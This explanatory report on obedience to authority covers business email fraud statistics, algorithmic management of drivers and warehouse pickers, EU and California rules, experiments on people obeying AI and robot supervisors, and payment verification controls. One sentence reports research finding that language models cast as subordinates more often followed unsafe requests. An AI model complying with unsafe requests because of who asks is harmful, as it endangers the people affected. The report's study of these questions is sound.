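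The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) gives a much larger figure, $55 billion, for October 2013 to December 2023. This is not directly comparable with the annual figures. An earlier version of the notice, which WaterISAC quotes, counted "exposed" losses, which include money that criminals tried to steal as well as money they got. The $55 billion total therefore probably includes many payments that never went through.

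In 2025, the FBI labeled 135 complaints about business email compromise as involving artificial intelligence, with losses of $30.3 million. These were about 0.5% of all complaints about business email compromise and 1% of the losses. The label depends on whether the complaint mentions AI, but a clerk who receives a fluent email cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams also do not realize how much AI was involved. It did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

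CyberScoop points out that all of these figures rely entirely on what victims tell the FBI, and that an unknown number of victims never report the crime. A company may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment. Other victims file more than one complaint. The FBI tries to remove duplicate losses, and warns that its figures can change as investigations proceed.

The most important gap for the study of obedience is the number of attempts, which is as uncertain here as it was for the restaurant calls. Without it, researchers cannot use the losses to calculate how often employees obey. The FBI asks victims to report the fraud whatever the amount, so some complaints may describe failed attempts, but many employees probably just delete the email.

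The fraud can be profitable even if very few people obey. If each attempt costs a criminal *c* and each success brings in *L*, the criminal breaks even when the success rate is *c* ÷ *L*. If we use $123,000, the average loss per complaint in 2025, as a rough value for *L*, and suppose each attempt costs $100, the break-even rate is 100 ÷ 123,000, or about 0.08%. That is one success in 1,230 attempts. An elaborate approach costing $10,000 would have to work about 8% of the time to break even on the same sum, but criminals who go to that trouble presumably expect to steal more.

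The costs are assumptions, and criminals do not keep everything they steal. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team pursued 3,900 cases of all kinds and helped freeze 58% of the money. If criminals lost that share of every theft, the cheap approach would still break even if only about 0.2% of employees complied.

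## Gig and warehouse workers directed by software

A delivery rider takes her instructions from an app. Software assigns, paces and evaluates her work and disciplines her, which researchers call algorithmic management. Unlike a clerk who pays a criminal posing as her director, the rider is right about who her instructions come from, which is the company, but perhaps nobody there decided to send any particular one.

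The software assigns a task, such as a passenger to collect or an item to fetch, and sets a pace with a target or by comparing the worker with others. It measures the work through a phone, a scanner or customers' ratings, and turns the measurements into a score or ranking. Workers who score well may get a bonus or better jobs, while those who score badly may get a warning, less work or none. The score can also affect which task the software assigns next.

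Human managers do all of this too, but software can do it every few seconds for thousands of people, and a worker who objects to an instruction may have no one to raise the objection with.

### A driver's shift

Suppose a ride-hailing driver turns on her app at five in the afternoon. The software matches her with a nearby passenger, sets the fare and gives her a few seconds to accept. She accepts and follows the route on her screen, and the passenger rates her. Later the app offers her a bonus for completing a set number of rides by midnight. She earns nothing while she waits for requests. Gig workers in the United States and a dozen other countries described spending 30% to 50% of their working hours waiting without pay, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a statement calling for stronger protections.

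Most of what a driver sees on her screen looks like an offer, since she can decline a ride or ignore a bonus. But if declining a ride lowers her score, she may treat the offer as an order. Some workers told Human Rights Watch that bonuses, ratings and other pressure from the software had pushed them to accept unsafe work.

A driver may finish a shift without dealing with anyone at the company. She can write to customer support about an unfair complaint, but she has no dispatcher she can ask to reassign a ride. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, write that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and fire people. Drivers call being fired "deactivation" because the company shuts off their account and their income stops overnight.

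### A picker's shift

Warehouse pickers collect items from shelves to fill customers' orders. We know more about how software directs this work at Amazon because the CNIL, France's data protection authority, investigated the company's French warehouses. Its inspectors visited two of them in November 2019, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine*.

A warehouse picker identifies herself on a handheld scanner, which also gives her instructions, as the law firm BCLP explains in *Employee monitoring lessons from CNIL's EUR 32m fine*. Each scan adds to a record of her speed, her errors and the times when she stopped. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* reports that Amazon tracked 43 quality indicators through the scanners. For a worker putting items on shelves, a supervisor could look up his latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items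 scanned in the last hour, and any interruptions. The scanners could not fully track some other jobs, such as moving bins or training new staff.

Unlike the driver, the picker has a human supervisor. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes how supervisors used the data to coach struggling employees or move people to a busier task, and how the company assessed employees each week. A supervisor can take into account that a blocked aisle slowed a picker down, but he has to ask her about it, because the screen shows him only that she was slow.

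In December 2023, the CNIL fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million. The company appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which reduced the fine to €15 million two years later, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin on court decisions. The court disagreed with the CNIL about three indicators but agreed that Amazon kept its data for too long.

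| Practice | What it recorded | CNIL, 2023 | Council of State, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow Machine Gun" | Storing an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous scan | Unlawful | Lawful |
| "Idle time" | Ten minutes or more without a scan | Unlawful | Lawful |
| "Latency" | Shorter gaps between scans | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Keeping the indicators for 31 days | All of the above and more | Unlawful | Unlawful |

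The CNIL accepted that Amazon's business could justify using scanners, but objected that employees might have to account for every short interruption, which it thought put them under continuous pressure. The court considered the purpose of each indicator and found that the 1.25-second signal identified possible storage errors and did not set a working speed. It also found that the idle-time signal did not cover legally required breaks, and that the latency signal covered only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks.

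A measurement can influence workers even if the company never turns it into an order. A picker who knows that a ten-minute gap will appear on her supervisor's screen may keep moving even though nobody has told her to. The CNIL gave this pressure more weight than the court did, but neither measured how much the indicators changed the way people worked.

### How common these systems are

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed managers about software that automates or supports managerial tasks. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a trade union response to the results, reports that more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries took part. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* reports that 90% of the American managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with 79% in the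 four European countries and 40% in Japan.

In Europe, the OECD found that 35% of managers worked at firms with tools that evaluate workers' performance, ranging from 27% in Italy to 40% in France. In Japan, 32% worked at firms with monitoring tools, 25% at firms with tools that give instructions and 11% at firms with evaluation tools. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* reports that evaluation tools were very common only in the United States.

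The survey shows that algorithmic management has spread well beyond ride-hailing apps and Amazon, but not how many workers take orders from software. A firm counts as an adopter if it has one tool, which might be a scheduling program whose suggestions the manager changes every week. The survey also relied on managers, who believed the tools had improved their own decisions, though some worried that accountability was unclear.

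### What workers say about managerial AI

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers for about 90 minutes each and had them demonstrate the AI systems they used at work. Six were doctors, who could accept or reject the system's suggestions. Five worked in banking, where the system approved or refused loans and the workers had to explain the result to customers. The other five were two crew members at a chain, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst. The researchers classed the systems these five used as managers because the organization expected people to follow the output and justify any departure from it.

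These five complied by default and found it difficult to deviate. The recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Similarly, Milgram's subjects could continue without saying anything but had to argue with the experimenter to stop. One crew member at the chain called the scheduling system "a new manager" and said that a person now came in only once a week to check that staff were following it.

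Milgram's subjects heard the experimenter accept responsibility for any harm, whereas customers expected the bank employees to answer for loan refusals that the employees had not decided on and often could not explain. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one employee said. If people obey more readily when somebody else takes responsibility, as Milgram thought, these employees should have been unusually willing to object. Some thought the system had overlooked important circumstances, such as a bankruptcy caused by medical bills, but they had few ways to correct it.

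The other crew member missed talking to managers and colleagues, which the system had made less necessary. The researchers point out that workers had used these conversations to ask questions and negotiate exceptions. Most nurses who were free to consult colleagues refused to give an overdose, so losing these conversations could make a bad instruction harder to resist, though the interviews did not test this.

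Five people are too few to show how common any of this is, and none of them drove for a platform. Each kind of system also came mainly from one industry, so Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the system's role or the industry explained what people said. The interviews are more useful for showing people's different reasons for following software.

### Fear, pay and the right to direct

A driver may go where the app sends her because she fears deactivation, wants the money, or accepts that the company has a right to direct her. The trip can be the same in each case, but only the last motive makes it obedience in the sense that applied to the clerk and her invoice.

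Many gig workers have good reason to fear losing their accounts. Human Rights Watch cites a survey of more than 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, or roughly €250 a week at most. Someone living on so little may follow every instruction and still think the company has no right to give it, which Kelman would have called compliance.

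An app can use pay to direct a driver without threatening her. Suppose it offers her a €40 bonus for completing 60 rides in a week, and she has completed 59. An €8 ride is now worth €48 to her, so she may accept one she would have turned down earlier in the week. She is responding to the money rather than obeying the company, since she would probably do the same for a rival that offered as much.

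People's acceptance of the software's right to direct them is the hardest motive to observe. The recruiting director comes closest to showing it, because he could reject the AI's recommendation and described no punishment for doing so. But he also said that anyone who disagreed had to explain themselves to the team, so he may have just wanted to avoid the trouble. The supply chain analyst is closer to a person who has been persuaded, because he followed the system at least partly out of agreement with its purpose. He thought that when people ignored it, "it breaks everything for everyone else."

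Some instructions don't depend on authority. A driver may follow the suggested route because the software has traffic data that she doesn't, much as Hofling's nurses assumed that a doctor knew the right dose. Most other instructions probably fall within Barnard's zone of indifference. A picker seldom has a view on which shelf she should visit next, so going there shows little about whether she would act against her own judgment. Her response to an order that she thinks is unsafe would be much better evidence.

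A driver would probably go north as readily as south if the app told her to, but her fare and rating depend on following either instruction, so her willingness to follow both doesn't show whether she is obeying or responding to incentives. A platform could learn more by giving the same instructions in two cities and removing the bonuses and penalties in one. If drivers there stopped following instructions they disliked, fear and pay would explain most of the difference. If they continued, they might be obeying, trusting the software, or acting out of habit.

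### Following the system while somebody checks

The crew member who missed his colleagues also described what happened when an inspector found that staff were not following the scheduling system. They followed it for a while, he said, then "we just go back to what we want because we don't really like it." Kelman expected this of people who comply only because somebody in control is watching. It also shows that the staff were not convinced the system's schedule was better.

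The crew were suspicious of the system partly because it gave no reasons. One crew member wondered why the system always assigned the same colleague to the bar, and guessed it was because she was faster or better. A human manager might have explained the choice and perhaps persuaded him. Without an explanation, he went to his assigned station only while somebody enforced the system's instructions.

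Warehouse workers use subtler methods of resistance. In a 2025 study that Lee and colleagues cite, EunJeong Cheon and Ingrid Erickson described "work games," in which workers subvert the company's metrics while appearing to comply. Some of Milgram's subjects did something similar when they lied to the experimenter by telephone. Software is likewise limited to the information it receives. A scanner can record that a worker scanned an item, but not whether she handled it carefully.

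This resistance is good evidence that some people follow instructions they do not agree with. It is also evidence of disobedience, because a worker who manipulates the count is no longer doing what the company wants. It does not show that these workers reject the whole system. A crew member could dislike his station and still think that somebody has to assign the stations. The analyst thought that people lower in the hierarchy saw only their own tasks and not how ignoring the system affected everyone else.

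### Authority on loan from the employer

The scheduling system had authority at the chain because the company had adopted it and sent someone to enforce it. It was in a similar position to the ordinary man whom Milgram's experimenter left in charge of the shocks. A picker would have no reason to follow her usual instructions if they came from a stranger's app.

The employer can also change or withdraw the authority it has delegated to software. According to SecurityWeek, Amazon responded to the CNIL's decision by saying it would turn off the warning for fast scans and extend the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30. A 20-minute interruption would no longer trigger the idle-time warning, although nobody had changed the picker's mind about how long a pause should be.

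A worker's on-site supervisor may have much less power than the employer. Lee and colleagues cite 2026 research in which frontline supervisors had to answer for the results of algorithmic management that they could neither fully understand nor contest. A picker's supervisor may agree that a target is unreasonable and still be unable to change it. To the picker, the software may seem to be in charge, even though an executive could switch it off. Interviews cannot easily show how much authority the software would have without that executive, which is a reason to run controlled experiments with AI supervisors.

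### The European directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organize paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions. About 43 million people in the EU work this way. The EU adopted the directive in October 2024 and gave member states until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law.

Many platforms treat their workers as freelancers. Under the EU's directive on platform work, if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that those facts can include automated monitoring and decisions, and that they count for more than the wording of the contract. A platform that tells its drivers what to do will therefore find it harder to claim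 that it only sells them a service. Weber drew a similar line between economic power and authority.

The directive also bars platforms from letting software alone decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, according to Financiarul's *Termenul de preluare în lege a regulilor UE pentru curierii și șoferii*. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision that affects their rights and for a person to review it, and the platform must reply to a review request within two weeks. Platforms must also explain how they monitor workers, and may not read their private conversations, track them off duty or predict whether they will join a union.

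Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline for adopting the EU's platform work rules, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted some of the rules, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. Spain had introduced its own presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium in 2023, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law.

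The European Commission can sue countries that miss the deadline. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for delays over a different directive, on whistleblowers. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will weaken their existing labor laws. For now, a driver's right to have a person decide whether she keeps her account depends largely on where she works.

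### California's law on firing

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act on September 30, 2026. It probably takes effect on July 1, 2027, the date given in TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives January 1, but that is when two related laws, on workplace surveillance and layoffs, take effect.

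Under the act, an employer may not discipline or fire an employee by relying solely on an automated system. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews. If software reviews an employee's timecards and reports that she is chronically absent, but her file shows that she was on protected leave, the employer may not use that result to fire her. Employees disciplined or fired primarily on the basis of such a system must also receive a written notice, and can ask for a description of the data it used about them.

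The act is narrower than a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. That bill would have covered independent contractors and many more decisions, including job assignments, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains. It would also have limited employers' use of customer ratings. Newsom thought that limit could stop companies from rewarding their best workers, according to *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025). The act omits protections for gig workers, so in California it can help a picker employed by a warehouse but not a driver who works as an independent contractor.

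The directive and the act mainly require a person to take part when a worker may lose her job or her account. Under both, software can still assign work and set its pace, so most of the instructions she follows during a shift can still come from it.

The reviewer is also an employee, and may be as reluctant as the recruiting director to make the decision "that needs defending." A manager who checks 50 proposed dismissals in a day could approve them all without thinking much about any of them. California's corroboration requirement makes this harder, because the manager must also point to evidence that supports the dismissal. But a manager who looks only for evidence that agrees with the software may still dismiss a worker he would have kept if he had examined her case himself.

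## Experiments in which a machine gives the orders

A warehouse picker or driver who follows instructions from software is also responding to pay, penalties and the employer behind it. Experimenters can remove much of this complication by having a person instruct one group and a machine instruct another, with everything else the same. They have done this with robots, computer programs and AI supervisors. In most of these experiments people obeyed the machine to some extent, but usually less than they obeyed a person.

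### An order to cut a single parent's pay

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, ran four online experiments with 1,701 people. In the first, each participant played a human resources officer at a company that had to cut some salaries by up to $5,000. The case concerned Jamie Williams, a personal assistant who earned $38,500 and was raising a two-year-old alone.

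The participant suggested a cut. The participant's supervisor then sent an instruction that Williams should lose more than the average, $4,151, because a single parent would probably miss more days than other employees. After that, the participant made a final recommendation.

Some participants had a human supervisor, a senior HR specialist called Alex Davie, while the others were supervised by an AI program called CompNet. Both groups saw an organizational chart with the supervisor above them, and read that the supervisor would evaluate their work and decide their promotions and raises.

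Lanz and colleagues measured how far each participant moved toward the instruction:

adherence = (final cut − initial cut) ÷ (instructed cut − initial cut)

Participants scored 0 if they ignored the instruction and 1 if they carried it out in full. The average was 0.24 under the AI supervisor and 0.31 under the human. Suppose a participant first suggested a cut of $1,000, which is $3,151 less than the instructed $4,151. At the average score, the final cut would be $1,000 + 0.24 × $3,151, or $1,756, under the AI and $1,977 under the human. Williams's salary would therefore fall by $221 more under the human, but the typical participant stayed well short of the full cut under either supervisor.

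The difference was statistically significant but small. Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was 0.24. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random participant with the human supervisor would adhere more than one with the AI supervisor about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

A score of 0.24 is also harder to interpret than the number of people who reached 450 volts. A participant who moved a quarter of the way may have been looking for a compromise, or may have been partly persuaded, since the supervisor's instruction came with an argument, although a poor one. Williams was also imaginary, so nobody's promotion depended on the answer.

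### Perceived mind

Perceived mind is the extent to which people think someone or something can plan, reason, and feel emotions such as compassion. In the first experiment, participants thought CompNet had less of a mind than Davie, and those who saw more mind in their supervisor adhered more. But they rated the supervisor after making their decision, so some may have attributed more mind to the supervisor because they had just done what it or he wanted. Lanz and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments in which they varied how much of a mind the supervisor seemed to have.

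| Experiment | People | Adherence to AI | Adherence to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay cut, written instruction | 491 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 2. Pay cut, two kinds of AI | 443 | 0.27 (basic), 0.27 (humanlike) | 0.37 |
| 3. Pay cut, two kinds of human | 447 | 0.27 | 0.42 (thoughtful), 0.26 (less so) |
| 4. Bonus for a partner | 320 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

In the second experiment, one version of the AI had a human name and a humanlike voice, and was described as able to experience emotions. Participants thought it had more of a mind than the basic version, but they did not follow it any more closely.

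The third experiment compared two human supervisors. Participants adhered much more to the instructions of one known for compassion and planning than to those of one who had difficulty with both. They adhered to the second supervisor no more than to the AI, although they thought he had more of a mind. Perceived mind therefore seems to explain the difference between the two humans better than the difference between humans and AI. Even the difference between the two humans could have another cause. Participants may have thought the supervisor who struggled to plan was bad at his job, or assumed that the compassionate one had already considered what the cut would do to Williams.

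Lanz and colleagues suggest another explanation, that participants may have assumed a human supervisor knew something about Williams that justified the cut. Hofling's nurses similarly trusted that a doctor must have a reason for the dose.

An exploratory analysis of the first experiment found that the gap in obedience between human and AI supervisors was largest among people who said they generally obey their bosses without question. A habit of obeying human bosses may therefore not carry over to software. But the analysis estimated only the size of the gap, so these people may have obeyed the AI about as much as other participants did and obeyed the human more than others did.

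### When a real person stood to lose money

The fourth experiment replaced the imaginary employee with a partner whom participants met briefly in an online chat. Each participant recommended a bonus of up to 100 cents for the partner's work on a concentration task. Participants read a profile, invented by the researchers, that described the partner as an unemployed single parent with a child under three. A human or AI supervisor then wrote that single parents of young children are often tired or distracted, and suggested a bonus of 8 cents.

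Average adherence was 0.40 for the human supervisor and 0.29 for the AI. At those averages, someone who first offered 50 cents would end up offering about 33 cents under the human and 38 cents under the AI. In the end, the researchers paid everyone the same bonus.

This is the strongest of the four experiments, because participants thought they were taking money from a real person. But they could also earn up to 20 cents if their recommendation matched the partner's performance, which the supervisor's message predicted. Some participants may have lowered the bonus because they thought the prediction was right. The human supervisor's message cited experience and the AI supervisor's cited data, so the gap between the two could partly reflect whether participants trusted experience or data more.

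None of the four experiments included a harmless instruction for comparison, so they cannot show whether people are especially reluctant to follow an AI's unethical orders or are less willing to follow its orders in general.

### Generosity on an AI's recommendation

*Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) tested the opposite kind of request. In six experiments, Chinese participants imagined that a human or AI supervisor recommended something generous, such as giving 5,600 yuan of a 10,000-yuan bonus to a colleague in trouble. The researchers scored participants with the same formula that Lanz and colleagues used.

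People again followed the AI less. When the supervisor recommended 416 hours of volunteering a year, average compliance was 0.67 for the human and 0.34 for the AI. In one of the donation experiments, the averages were 1.02 and 0.67, so people with a human supervisor on average went slightly past the recommended amount. If people are less willing to follow an AI even when it recommends a good deed, their reluctance to cut Williams's pay when an AI told them to was probably not mainly a moral objection. An organization therefore could not rely on this reluctance to stop only bad instructions.

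Xu and colleagues think people follow an AI supervisor less than a human one because they worry less about how it evaluates them. To test this, they told some participants that the supervisor would evaluate everything they did, including the donation, and told others that the donation would not count. Average compliance was 0.61 when it counted and 0.26 when it did not. Compliance was clearly higher under the human supervisor than under the AI only when the donation counted (0.72 versus 0.50).

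This looks like compliance in Kelman's sense, because people gave more when somebody who controlled their evaluation would know. Being evaluated also had a larger effect than having a human boss. An AI whose evaluations affected people's actual pay might therefore get more compliance than one in an imagined scenario, though Xu and colleagues did not test this.

Perceived mind explains their results less well. Overall ratings of the supervisor's mind did not explain the gap between human and AI, although one part of the scale, the supervisor's ability to communicate, explained some of it. Making the AI more humanlike did help in their last experiment, where an AI that introduced itself in the first person as "Archie" scored 0.62, compared with 0.42 for one described as an algorithm and 0.72 for a human. Lanz and colleagues had found no benefit from a similar change, perhaps because people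 welcome a friendly AI that recommends volunteering but not one that tells them to punish a single parent. This is only a guess, since the experiments also differed in country and wording.

All six experiments measured what people said they would do with imaginary time and money. The supervisors made recommendations rather than giving orders, and one message stated that participants remained free to choose. The results are therefore better evidence of a boss's influence than of strict obedience.

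### A robot beside the shock generator

Robots let researchers test obedience face to face. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) used the shortened, ten-switch version of Milgram's procedure. A professor gave the orders to 20 people, and a humanoid robot gave them to another 20.

Eighteen people in each group pressed all ten switches. Of the two who defied the professor, one stopped at the seventh switch and the other at the ninth, while the two who defied the robot stopped at the eighth, according to Science in Poland. Maj said that, as far as the team knew, nobody had previously shown that people would harm another person because a robot told them to.

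Grzyb and colleagues concluded that it made no difference whether a professor or a robot gave the orders. The experiment shows that some people will follow a robot's order to hurt someone, but it is too small to show that they obey a robot as readily as a professor. In each group, 18 of 20 people obeyed, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 70% to 97%. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 21 percentage points more obedience to the professor to about 21 points more to the robot.

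The researchers could also have missed a large difference. Two people defied the professor. If eight had defied the robot, only 60% would have obeyed it, yet the difference would still not have been significant at the usual 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. Significance would have required nine refusals. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 75% and 63%, researchers would need about 230 people in each group.

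The psychologists had written the robot's instructions, and their university laboratory ran the session, so people who obeyed the robot may have been obeying the psychologists. Similarly, Milgram's subjects obeyed an ordinary man more often when the experimenter had put him in charge than when the man had appointed himself.

### Renaming files until told to stop

Researchers at the University of Manitoba had already found a way to study obedience to robots without shocks. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which people changed the extensions of computer files by hand, from "jpg" to "png." The batches grew from 10 files to 5,000, and the participants did not know how many there would be. When they tried to stop, the experimenter used prods modeled on Milgram's. The session ended after 80 minutes.

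For some people the experimenter was a man in a lab coat, and for others a robot 58 centimeters (about 23 inches) tall, according to Discover's *apparently we all welcome our new robot overlords*. Both were called Jim. The man kept 86% of people working to the end, and the robot 46%. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that people continued for the robot even after saying that they wanted to quit, so these figures are evidence of people acting against their own wishes. Some thought the robot must be malfunctioning, and some assumed that a person was really in charge.

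A small, childlike robot may be a poor test of how people respond to machines in general. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, also tried a disc-shaped robot, which 38% of people obeyed, and a machine resembling a computer server, which 50% obeyed. They found no reliable effect of the robot's body and suggested that its perceived authority might matter more. Their rates for the man and the small robot are identical to the 2013 figures, so those results probably come from the same sessions and should not count as a second confirmation.

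Psychologists in Poland, including the three who ran the robot version of Milgram's experiment, used the file task again in a study published in 2025. SWPS University reports that 63% of people obeyed a humanoid robot called Pepper and 75% obeyed a human. People who worked under the robot renamed an average of 224 files, compared with 355 for those who worked under the human.

They took 82 seconds per file on average, compared with 23 under a human. At that pace, they would have renamed only about 100 files if everyone had worked for the same length of time. The average may include a few people who almost stopped working without refusing outright. Their behavior would resemble that of the warehouse workers who appeared to comply while subverting the company's metrics, and a simple obedience rate would not show it.

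The gap between obedience to a robot and obedience to a human was 40 percentage points in Manitoba and 12 in Poland. The gap could be smaller in Poland because people had become more used to taking instructions from machines in the years between the studies, but the Polish team also used a different robot in a different country. SWPS University's announcement gives no sample size, so part of the difference could also be chance.

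Haring and colleagues also found a large gap between human and robot coaches in experiments on tiring work. People searched radar images for targets while a coach urged them to continue. In one version, they kept going for about 28 minutes with a human coach but only about 10 with a robot.

People do not always obey a human more than a machine. In a 2019 experiment, either a human on a video link or a virtual character on a screen told people to perform up to 18 embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse. About 45% of each group completed all 18. The human was not in the room, which may have reduced obedience to him, as it did when Milgram's experimenter gave his orders by telephone.

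Giving a robot more power can also make it less persuasive. Saunderson and Nejat had a robot try to change people's answers on tests of attention and memory. It succeeded more often when it acted as a peer than when it controlled participants' rewards and penalties. People may have resented a robot with power over their money. However, changing an answer at a robot's suggestion is closer to taking advice than to obeying.

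*Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot* (2018) describes a field experiment in which a robot acted as a guard at the exit of a building. About 60% of people followed its directions, although nobody had told them it had any right to direct them. Those who obeyed found the robot less aggressive than those who disobeyed did. Trust may therefore have mattered more than intimidation, as it may have for the pedestrians who obeyed Bickman's uniformed guard.

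Science in Poland describes research on building evacuations in which most people followed a robot's directions even when it sent them toward a dark room with no visible exit. They probably trusted the robot to lead them out, so the result is better evidence of misplaced trust than of obedience to authority.

### A manager that paid less

Most of these machines followed a script or existed only in a description. For *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built two AI managers that actually evaluated people's work. They had 382 players of the video game Minecraft each try three times to make an iron pickaxe, with ten minutes per attempt. A visible manager watched and then rated the worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly.

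The human managers, who were skilled players, rated 32% of attempts as intermediate and 46% as advanced. An intermediate attempt paid 20 cents and an advanced one 50 cents, so the average wage was about 29 cents per attempt. One AI manager, which applied rules about how quickly a worker progressed toward the pickaxe, rated 88% of attempts as intermediate and 1% as advanced. Its average wage was about 18 cents, roughly 40% less.

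Workers under this AI did not rate their treatment as less fair overall, and the researchers found no reliable drop in motivation. When a human manager rated workers below their own estimate of their skill, they felt the rating was unfair, but they reacted less strongly when the AI gave the low rating. Dong and colleagues think people take a harsh rating less personally when they see no intention behind it. In another condition, human managers saw the AI's recommendation before they gave their own rating, and workers again reacted more strongly to low ratings.

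If this explanation is right, a machine's apparent lack of a mind might make people less willing to carry out its orders, as Lanz and colleagues first thought, but also less likely to protest when it decides something about them.

The finding on motivation is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Dong and colleagues also tested a second AI manager, which had learned from people's ratings of gameplay videos. It paid 60% less than the humans did, and motivation fell by an estimated 0.14, compared with 0.07 under the rule-based AI. The 95% interval for the change under the rule-based AI runs from −0.20 to 0.05, so it may have lowered motivation just as much.

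Each worker also had only one kind of manager and could not talk to other workers, so nobody saw her own pay fall by 40%, and most had no way to know that a human would have paid more. A driver who compares her earnings with a colleague's might react differently. The workers already wanted to make the pickaxe, so the experiment shows how people accept an AI's judgment of their work, not whether they would follow its orders against their own judgment.

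The human managers who saw the AI's recommendations paid an average of 26 cents, much closer to the 29 cents that other human managers paid than to the AI's 18.

### The missing experiment with language models

The two Minecraft managers were not language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. CompNet sent every participant the same prepared argument, and the robots in Manitoba and Poland had a fixed set of prods. A supervisor built on a current language model could answer each objection, explain an order in several ways, and remember what had worked on that person before. Its results could therefore be quite different from those of a 58-centimeter robot that repeats itself.

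Searches in October 2026 found no experiment that made a current language model people's supervisor and measured whether they obeyed it, though such work may exist. In a related study, *AI versus humans as authority figures*, Suri, Gaechter and Kube (2026) use a rule-compliance experiment to study AI as an authority, and they describe its effects on behavior as poorly understood. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) assigned 165 people to groups to study how AI affects their moral decisions, but it concerns conformity, not orders. Researchers have also studied how language models respond to authority. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reports that models cast as subordinates were more likely to follow unsafe requests.

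An experiment with a language model would have to separate the model's authority from its skill at arguing. Researchers could have the model send everyone the same messages, but tell half the participants that it was their supervisor and the other half that it was an adviser with no power over them. If more people in the group told it was their supervisor carried out a request they disliked, the model's position would explain the difference, because its arguments would be identical. The researchers could then let the model reply freely and measure how much more often people complied.

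## Controls against illegitimate instructions

Milgram's subjects had to decide alone, within seconds, whether to carry out an order. Many organizations have rules that make part of that decision for subordinates. Companies limit what one person can order alone and make staff confirm who sent an instruction. Airlines and hospitals encourage junior staff to object, and armies require soldiers to refuse some orders.

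### One forged payment

Suppose a criminal posing as a company's chief executive emails an accounts clerk, telling her to pay $250,000 today to a new supplier for a confidential project. The clerk's first protection is independent verification, which means confirming the instruction through a second channel that the sender does not control.

*Best Practices for Businesses to Detect the BEC Scam* (2023), a checklist for companies, advises staff to confirm an emailed request by phone and a phoned request by email, using contact details they already know are correct. For example, a clerk who receives a fraudulent email requesting a payment in the chief executive's name would call the chief executive on the number in the company directory, and the fraud would fail because he knows nothing about the payment.

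To get past a callback check, the criminal has to answer the call himself. He could put his own number in the email, which is why JPMorgan tells companies never to call back on a number from the message. He could also phone the clerk first. Nacha (2024), which runs the American network for direct bank payments, warns that caller ID can display a false name, so she should hang up and call a number she knows. The Arup employee checked a suspicious message by joining a video call, but the criminals controlled that call too. If the clerk calls a number she already knows, the criminal needs control of the chief executive's real phone or the company's directory, which is much harder to get than a convincing email address.

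A fraudster might also wait until nobody can reach the chief executive. eWeek's *FBI Crime Report Lists Business Email Compromise as Top Scam* warns that criminals probably know when executives are on long flights, and advises companies never to treat an unanswered call as a reason to approve a payment.

The company's other protection, separation of duties, applies no matter who sent the email. It divides a transaction among several people so that nobody can complete it alone. In this company, someone in purchasing has to add a new supplier's bank details before the clerk can enter a payment, and any payment above $50,000 also needs the finance director's approval. The FBI recommends that companies consider such dual approval for transfers. Even if the email fools the clerk, purchasing may notice that there is no contract with the supplier, or the finance director may ask the chief executive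 about the payment. The criminal would have to deceive all three employees or take over the accounts they use to approve payments.

Dual approval also covers a case that a callback misses. If the chief executive is stealing from the company and sent the email himself, he will confirm it when the clerk calls. The finance director can still refuse, because the rules do not let the chief executive order such a large payment alone.

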